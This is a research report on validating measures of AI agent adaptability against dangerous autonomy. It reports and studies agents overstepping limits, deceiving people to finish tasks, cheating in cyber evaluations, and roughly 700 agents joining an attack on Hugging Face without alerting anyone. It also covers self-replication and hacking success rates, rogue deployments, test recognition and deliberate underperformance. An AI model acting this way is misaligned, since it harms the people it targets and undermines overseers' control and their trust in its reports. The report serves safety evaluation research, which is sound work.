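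In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) argue that recovery depends on how an agent and its environment interact, and isn't a by-product of the model's size or design. On several tool-use tests, they closely predicted how far agents' recoveries would fall short of the best possible, using an observable efficiency score. If they are right, any test of the model alone will miss part of what determines recovery. But their evidence comes from tool use, so it doesn't show whether skill at abstraction helps.

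### One deep ability or many trained together?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Either could produce the high correlations that Epoch AI and Krakauer found.

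If solving abstraction puzzles and recovering from obstacles depend on one deep ability, a high puzzle score is evidence that a model will recover well, even from obstacles its developer never considered. If they depend on many abilities, a high score may only show that the developer worked on puzzles. A developer could then improve recovery without changing the puzzle score, so a low score would be little reassurance that a dangerous agent would recover poorly.

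Researchers could help separate the two explanations by training copies of a model on new abstraction puzzles, with no practice at using tools, and then breaking the copies' tools. Better recovery would favour the deep explanation, while better puzzle scores with no improvement in recovery would favour the contingent one.

Epoch AI suggests checking, without any training, whether models' scores on an unusual task they haven't practised still track their general capability. A strong correlation would favour the deep explanation, but outsiders don't know what the models have practised. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, so published benchmarks may exaggerate the exceptions.

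The evidence so far is mixed. Krakauer still found agreement after removing the time trend, which suggests some shared ability. Epoch AI's second component is evidence against this, as are two other results. Zhu and colleagues found that recovery improved more slowly with model size than ordinary success did. In Singh and colleagues' training experiment, practice on changed tasks helped a small model with other changed tasks but not with ordinary ones.

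Both explanations could be partly right. Working out a new rule may draw on a general ability that puzzles measure, while checking a tool's results may be a habit that developers have to train separately. If so, puzzle scores should predict recovery better among agents told to check their results than among agents that weren't. The three models above show the opposite pattern, but three is far too few to settle the question.

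## What real outcomes could a measure be checked against?

The most practical outcomes to check a measure against are simulated attacks, which are relevant to danger, and records of agents doing ordinary work, which contain unplanned obstacles. Real incidents of dangerous autonomy matter most, but they have been too few, and outsiders know too little about each, to show whether a score predicts them.

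### The criterion problem

Psychologists can at least check a test of adaptability against supervisors' ratings of their staff. Measures of dangerous autonomy have no such readily available check, partly because dangerous autonomy is rare. Suppose one agent does something seriously harmful in 1 of every 10,000 runs and another in 2 of every 10,000. A tester who runs each agent 1,000 times has a 74% chance of seeing no incident from either, even though the second causes serious harm twice as often.

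Many incidents may also go unreported, because the company running an agent is usually the first to find out what it did and may be the only one. An agent that is good at getting past obstacles may also be good at avoiding notice, and then the most capable agents would be missing from the record.

Incidents also depend on what an agent is inclined to do. Suppose that two agents each make 100,000 runs:

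| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 10 | 100 |
| Attempts that get past the obstacles | 9 (90%) | 30 (30%) |

Agent A is three times as good at getting past obstacles, but Agent B causes more than three times as many incidents. If a tester checked a perfect measure of adaptability against the number of incidents, the measure would appear to rank the two agents the wrong way round. The tester should instead check it against the share of attempts that succeed, which requires counting failed attempts too.

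The possible outcomes differ in how closely they resemble dangerous autonomy, how often they occur, how accurately anyone records them, and whether outside researchers can see the data:

| Outcome | Relevance | Frequency | Reliability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dangerous tasks | Fairly high | High, because testers can repeat them | High | Results mostly public, some tasks secret |
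| Supervised field trials | Medium | Low | Medium | Selected stories and totals |
| Driverless-car records | Low | Very high | High for crashes, lower for odd behaviour | Partial |
| Expert assessments | High | Low | Hard to judge | Conclusions public, much of the evidence private |
| Real incidents | Highest | Very low | Low | Poor |

### Simulated dangerous tasks

An AI agent that copied itself onto other computers would be hard to shut down. RepliBench, a test from AISI, breaks this self-replication into 86 small tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists RepliBench alongside separate tests of what agents are inclined to do, such as PropensityBench.

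The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. Keeping access most resembles persisting despite setbacks, so an average over all the tasks could hide a weakness there. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world.

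Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence at once. An agent had to break into a practice server, copy a language model and its scaffold onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. Each server had one easy, deliberately planted weakness and no further defences. These are four of the ten models tested:

| Model | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
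|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded equally often when they tried, but GPT-5.4 refused much more often. A tester validating a measure of adaptability should therefore use the success rate with refusals excluded. Even that rate doesn't show whether a model would attempt the task on its own initiative, because the researchers told every agent what to do.

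The models' results also aren't strictly comparable. The Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model instead of themselves, and each did the whole job alone. The Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent, and Qwen3.5-122B's largest drop in success rate came at this handover. It gained full control of the server in 64% of runs, but the second agent found the files to copy in only 26%. Some of that drop may be due to the scaffold.

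These practice servers put few obstacles in an agent's way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a self-replication scenario with limited resources, which is closer to what a test of adaptability needs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a cyberattack test that covers adaptation and recovery from intermediate failures. Average success was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. But success rates, like METR's time horizons, don't show whether the better model recovered from more failures or had fewer of them.

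AISI's hardest test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of tests with the models' cyber safeguards turned off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical time and cost:

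| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI had expected it to last much longer. Success probably required adaptation, because the agents received only a goal, and AISI says they formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools.

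A test that two models always pass and a third always fails is almost useless as a criterion, though. Any measure that ranks both Astra models above Sol would predict the result perfectly, and so would the models' release dates. Time and cost are more informative because they also separate the two Astra models. A moderately difficult range, on which different models succeed 20% to 80% of the time, would be better still.

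Zero Energy had automated defences, but nobody was watching the network and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI plans to test models separately starting from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. Adding a defender to half of the runs and comparing the results would be more useful for testing adaptability.

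### An agent left to run a shop

Field trials expose agents to problems that nobody designed. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be human.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a second agent as its manager. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The agents still handled some unexpected situations badly, according to Anthropic's account of phase two:

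| What happened | What the agents did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| An employee proposed fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids | Both agents were ready to go ahead | Another employee told them about the law, and the manager cancelled the plan |
| An employee reported thefts from the shop's fridge | Claudius proposed demanding payment from the unidentified thieves, then tried to hire the employee as a guard for less than the minimum wage | Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, and it backed down |
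| An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one name for the manager | Claudius believed the claim and later announced that a human employee had been elected chief executive | The people overseeing the project reversed the decision |

No tool returned an error in any of these cases, and each time a person had to step in. In the first two, the agents seem not to have noticed the problem, since they dropped their plans once somebody explained it. This fits the results from ToolMaze, where a general warning helped agents most with silent faults. But Anthropic chose these stories because they were striking, and doesn't report how many unexpected problems the agents solved without help, so these three cases can't give a recovery rate.

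Profit is a poor outcome to check against because the models, tools, instructions and customers all changed between the phases. Anthropic says it helped that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, so some of the improvement may have come from an easier job. The number of times per week that people had to rescue the agents, excluding routine help such as stacking shelves, would be a better outcome.

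The shop has a matching simulation, Vending-Bench, built by Anthropic's partner Andon Labs. Anthropic says that such simulations "only get you so far" and that the real shop revealed many kinds of unexpected situations. But it gives no simulation scores to compare with the shop's results, so the trial doesn't show whether the models that do best in Vending-Bench also run the best shops. To find out, Anthropic would have to run several models in both, with the same scaffold and similar customers. It took a step in that direction by letting Wall Street Journal reporters try both phases' setups in their newsroom.

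### A good average with badly handled exceptions

Driverless cars have a large operating record, which other agents lack. They aren't language models that use tools, so their record can't validate a test of such agents, but it helps show what a large record can miss.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has reported that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A company could have a record like that even if its cars handled rare events poorly. For example, they might often drive into construction closures on freeways but always stop before hitting anything.

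These mistakes would not add to the count of injury crashes, so the company's average would still look excellent. To learn how well the cars handle closures, an analyst would need to know how many closures they encountered and how many they handled correctly.

An agent could complete 99% of its record-processing jobs and still fail every time the date format changed. AI companies hold logs from so many ordinary runs that even rare obstacles would appear often enough to study. To use these logs as a check, the companies would have to label the obstacles and report results for them separately.

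A large record can also stop growing just when it becomes most interesting. If a regulator barred the cars from freeways because of their mistakes, the record would gain no more evidence of how they handle freeway closures.

### Asking experts to judge the risk

Experts can combine evidence that no single test captures. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

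In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were strong at engineering work that a computer can check, but much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

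This judgement bears more directly on dangerous autonomy than any score does, because it distinguishes starting a harmful course of action from sustaining one. But it can't yet serve as a criterion for comparing agents, because it covers the four companies' agents as a group, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also describes agents from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

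Expert judgements may also agree with test scores because the experts used those scores to decide how dangerous an agent is. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. METR's evidence, for example, included results from six benchmarks. Testers could avoid contamination by asking experts to judge individual agents without seeing the adaptability scores under study.

The companies' influence is another limitation. Any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the release of its information, and each could redact or anonymise private details. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

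METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. This complicates the division between ability and inclination. If being blocked makes an agent more likely to misbehave, obstacles affect how often it attempts something harmful as well as how often it succeeds. A tester who puts an obstacle in an agent's path should therefore record both whether the agent got past it and whether it broke any rules to do so.

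### Learning from real incidents

Axios reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that in July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that none of them alerted OpenAI. AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

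These are the most relevant outcomes available, but they are hard to use for validation. The 700 agents exchanged messages and divided up the work, so statistically they are much closer to one case than to 700. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face case covered only a small part of what happened. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the data, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

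Incidents also depend on which models happened to be running. A model can have no recorded incidents because it is safe, because it is incapable, or because it never had the chance to cause one. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved in the Hugging Face case, but this is no evidence that Astra couldn't have done the same.

Less serious misbehaviour is much more common. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Researchers could collect enough of these cases to compare models, but a count of them would mainly measure how inclined each model is to misbehave. To learn about its ability to adapt, they would also need to know what happened when something blocked the agent.

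For each incident, investigators could publish which models and scaffolds were involved, how many obstacles the agents met, how many they overcame and whether a person had to stop them. They could do this without explaining how the agents got past any safeguard. If they also published the models' test scores from before the incident, outsiders could start to compare tests with real events.

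## How could one test whether a measure predicts dangerous autonomy?

Researchers could record forecasts before they know the outcomes, then check whether an adaptability score makes the forecasts more accurate for models they didn't use to develop the forecasting method. Nobody seems to have done this for dangerous autonomy. The closest attempt is an OpenAI study that forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT, with mixed results.

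According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), researchers rarely validate AI benchmarks against the outcomes that the scores are meant to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour.

### Planning the study

Suppose that researchers want to know whether the recovery rate on ToolMaze predicts how well agents persist against a defender. They could proceed as follows:

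1. Choose the outcome and write down how to measure it. Here it is the share of attempts in which an agent gets back into a simulated company network after a defender revokes its password, not counting refusals.
2. Score 30 existing models on ToolMaze and on every competing measure, with the same scaffolds and budgets, and measure their outcomes.
3. Use these 30 models to fit a formula that converts scores into a predicted success rate.
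4. When ten new models come out, score them in the same way. Publish a forecast for each one, along with the planned analysis and the result that would count as failure.
5. Have a separate team, which hasn't seen the scores, measure the ten outcomes. If the outcome is a real incident, this step means waiting.
6. Compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

The new models matter because a formula can fit the first 30 partly by chance. Rankings can fail to carry over even between similar tests. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition with 149 teams whose agents faced both a public test and a hidden one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams on the planning track and −0.13 for 13 teams on the execution track, though the second figure is too imprecise to show whether the rankings were related. The paper also lists numerical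 results that would refute its position, which is a good example for step 4.

### How much does the measure add?

To find the recovery rate's incremental validity, the researchers should first make baseline forecasts from three things: the model's release date, an index of general capability and a static abstraction score. They then add the recovery rate and see how much the forecasts improve:

incremental validity = average error of the baseline forecasts − average error with the measure added

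Both averages must come from the ten new models. A suitable error for each model is the log score:

log score = −[s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast success rate, s is the actual one, and lower scores are better. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose that two of the new models look the same to the baseline formula but have different recovery rates:

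| | Actual success rate | Baseline forecast | Forecast with recovery rate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Model Q | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Average log score | | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The incremental validity is 0.07. That is a large gain, because even perfect forecasts would score 0.59.

The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result of each attempt, is also proper and easier to explain. But it hardly penalises serious underestimates of rare events. If something happens in 1% of runs, a forecast of 0.01% has an expected Brier score only 1% worse than the correct forecast's, but an expected log score 65% worse. The log score is therefore better for dangerous outcomes. It penalises a forecast of zero infinitely if the event happens, so forecasters should never state zero.

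Zhu's leaderboard study, *One Capability or Many?*, shows how hard it can be to improve on a baseline. It predicted scores on four tests of professional and agentic work for 96 model configurations, checking predictions only on configurations left out of the fitting. Release timing and model scale explained 46% of the variation in scores. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, and splitting those benchmarks into three factors raised this to 81%. The last gain appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but with methods based on decision trees, the plain average predicted better than the three factors.

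Zhu had also predicted that adjusting for release date would lower the main factor's share of the variation by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the prediction as not met. A validation study also needs to set its threshold in advance and keep to it, since researchers who can move the threshold afterwards can make almost any measure look useful. However, Zhu predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, so the study doesn't show that any benchmark predicts events outside a test.

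### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools, and then compared the forecasts with real use. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used graders to count the misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same graders to real GPT-5.4 conversations.

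The team registered its forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, but before any member had looked at the outcomes. It compared the forecasts with two baselines. For one, it used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before. For the other, it assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor.

The forecasts beat the existing tests in 6 of the 9 categories where a comparison was possible. They beat the no-change baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but were no better on average. Many rates had barely changed, which made "no change" a good forecast. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than the baseline in 8 of 11 categories. A study of adaptability should include a no-change baseline too, because a new model may do about as well as the developer's last one.

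The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulation didn't run the model in quite the same way as ChatGPT does. Testers who simulate a company network could make the same kind of mistake.

After seeing the outcomes, the team also found and corrected two errors in its baselines. Both corrections made its method look worse, and the team says the corrected comparison with the existing tests is no longer a strict confirmation.

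This study shows that a developer can forecast misbehaviour and check the forecasts against real use. But Williams and colleagues predicted each kind of misbehaviour from a simulation of the same misbehaviour, one reply at a time. Predicting sustained autonomy from a recovery rate is a much larger extrapolation, because it uses one behaviour to predict a different one that unfolds over many steps. The blinded forecasts also covered only one model, so they can't show whether a score separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

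### Few models and rare outcomes

There are few models to study, and many are closely related. If models from the same family resemble each other moderately (a correlation of 0.5), an average over 40 models from eight families of five is only about as precise as one over 13 unrelated models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by resampling whole families to calculate confidence intervals. Researchers should also hold out whole families when they test a forecast. Otherwise, the forecasting formula may succeed on a new model because it was fitted to a near-copy.

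Giving each model many tasks also helps, if the analysis keeps track of which results belong together. A multilevel model does this by estimating several sources of variation at once:

log-odds of success = baseline prediction + b × recovery rate + family effect + model effect − difficulty of the obstacle

The coefficient b measures how much the recovery rate matters. The family and model effects account for whatever else makes some models better than others. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of game programming, groups its 13 models by developer in this way, and Nguyen and Fithian group related tasks in METR's data. They also account for the similarity of repeated runs, so 100 runs of an agent on one task don't count as 100 independent pieces of evidence. Still, if 40 models each attempt 500 obstacles, there are only 40 recovery rates to compare.

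Predictions are also weaker when results fall in a narrow range, as puzzle scores do among the leading models. In *OpenGameEval*, 55% of model-task combinations had the model pass all 16 attempts or fail all 16. Researchers can choose obstacles that only some models overcome, and they can add weaker models to widen the range. But almost any measure will separate a very weak model from a leading one, so they should report the results for leading models separately.

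Williams and colleagues point out that the worst outcomes may be too rare to appear even in a simulation of a million conversations. Researchers usually study milder, more frequent outcomes instead, such as an agent bypassing a block without permission. This assumes that whatever predicts mild cases also predicts severe ones. Researchers can partly test the assumption by ranking outcomes by severity, from opening a restricted file to regaining access to a defended network. If the recovery rate predicts success less well as severity rises, they shouldn't extrapolate to the worst cases.

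Safeguards can also make a good measure look bad. Suppose a company sees a high recovery rate, adds strict monitoring and has no incidents, while a competitor's weaker agent runs unmonitored and causes several. A high recovery rate would then appear to predict safety. Researchers should therefore forecast what would happen without the safeguards, and check the forecast in a sealed simulation with the safeguards off. In real use, companies could record the attempts that a safeguard stopped as well as those that succeeded.

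### Models that recognise tests

A test score is a poor guide to real behaviour if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were from tests. Given one random transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Within each family of closed models, the newest model did best.

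These figures depend on how researchers question the models, since questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. The models also tended to rate real transcripts written by Claude as less test-like than those written by other models, whichever model was judging. A comparison that ignored this could rank the models wrongly.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. The model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same after saying that they are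 being tested. Both findings could be right, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The second paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

If every model deliberately underperformed on tests by the same amount, scores would be too low but the models' ranking would stay the same. It would be worse if only the strongest models did this. A weak agent might recover in 40% of cases both in tests and in real use, while a strong agent that could recover in 80% deliberately recovers in only 30% of tests. A validation study could then find that low scores predict danger.

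Making tests more realistic is the most promising way to keep models from recognizing them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports a scaffold whose runs none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of their simulated ones.

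Realism is harder to achieve for agents because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' replies. Without extra help, the imitation fooled a judge model in 11.6% of comparisons with a real run. When the imitator could consult the original run, the code, past tool replies and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. Using the original run also let them reproduce real tool failures, which they considered important because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour. This makes the method unusually suitable for testing adaptability, though a stronger judge might still spot the imitation.

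Testers can also directly estimate how much knowing about the test affects an agent's recovery rate. In half of the runs, they could tell the agent that it is being tested, then compare its recovery rate with that in the other half. A large difference would be a warning against using the score as a forecast. A small difference would be less informative if the agent had also recognised the test in the runs where it wasn't told.

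### How noise hides a relation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models instead of chance. Unreliable scores make a relation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the outcome)

If the true correlation between adaptability and dangerous autonomy is 0.6, and the reliabilities of their measures are 0.7 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.32. Researchers need about 20 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but about 75 for a correlation of 0.32, which is more than they are likely to find.

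More data on each model would help. If the outcome's reliability is 0.4, measuring it with four times as many comparable attempts raises its reliability to about 0.73. The observed correlation becomes 0.43, and about 40 models are enough.

Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the tasks into two halves and comparing the models' scores on them. They can then estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This correction assumes that the errors in the measure and the outcome are independent, and it becomes unstable when reliability is low. If chance made the outcome's reliability look like 0.1 instead of 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 1.2, which is impossible. In one demonstration with image classifiers, *Measured or Real?* (2026) found impossible values in 70 of 100 cases. Its safer method corrects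 only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and uses the upper end of each one's confidence interval.

The corrected figure helps show whether adaptability matters. Evaluators have only the noisy score when they make decisions, so the uncorrected figure describes how useful that score is in practice.

Noise in a control variable can also make a measure seem to improve predictions when it doesn't. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) gives the example of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The link disappears when researchers control for the recorded temperature, but it remains in 92% of simulations when they control for people's rough ratings of the heat. Sales then seem to predict deaths beyond what heat explains, only because the ratings measure heat badly. Larger samples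 make this error more likely.

A general capability index is also an imperfect measure, so the recovery rate could improve a forecast merely by being a second noisy measure of the same capability. It would then be wrong to attribute the improvement to adaptability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that estimate the underlying abilities separately from the measurement error. A simpler check is to add an equally reliable test of something else, such as mathematics, instead of the recovery rate. If that improves the forecast as much as the recovery rate does, the gain is not due to adaptability.

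### Do different tests of adaptability agree?

Researchers should also check that a recovery rate measures adaptability at all. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to do this in 1959: measure several abilities, each by several methods, and see which scores agree. For agents, the methods could be tasks with tools, websites and games. Each one can provide a score for recovery and another for ordinary success without obstacles. These are some of the correlations that researchers might find:

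| Pair of scores | Adaptability is a separate ability | The method dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with tools and recovery on websites | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Recovery with tools and ordinary success with tools | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Recovery with tools and ordinary success on websites | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The first correlation should be clearly above zero and higher than the other two. In the last column, the "recovery" score mostly measures how well a model uses tools.

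AI researchers have begun to use this test. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied it to personality traits in models that simulate users. Of 360 comparisons, 99% showed agreement across methods but only 68% met all three conditions, so agreement between two tests of the same thing is not enough on its own.

Existing benchmarks do worse. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models' results on 56 benchmarks, though their design did not pair every ability with every method. Tests of reasoning often agreed with tests of knowledge as strongly as with other tests of reasoning. A benchmark's scoring method was a better predictor of which others it agreed with than the ability it was supposed to measure. This effect was strongest for benchmarks judged by a language model.

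Several adaptability tests could agree just because they all use a judge model to decide whether an agent recovered. At least one should use software to check the final state of the database or website. Desai and colleagues left out tasks with more than one turn, so we can't tell from their data whether tests of agents have this problem. The cheapest way to find out would be to run one set of models, with the same scaffold, on the existing tests of broken tools, changed interfaces and unfamiliar games, and record both scores on each test.
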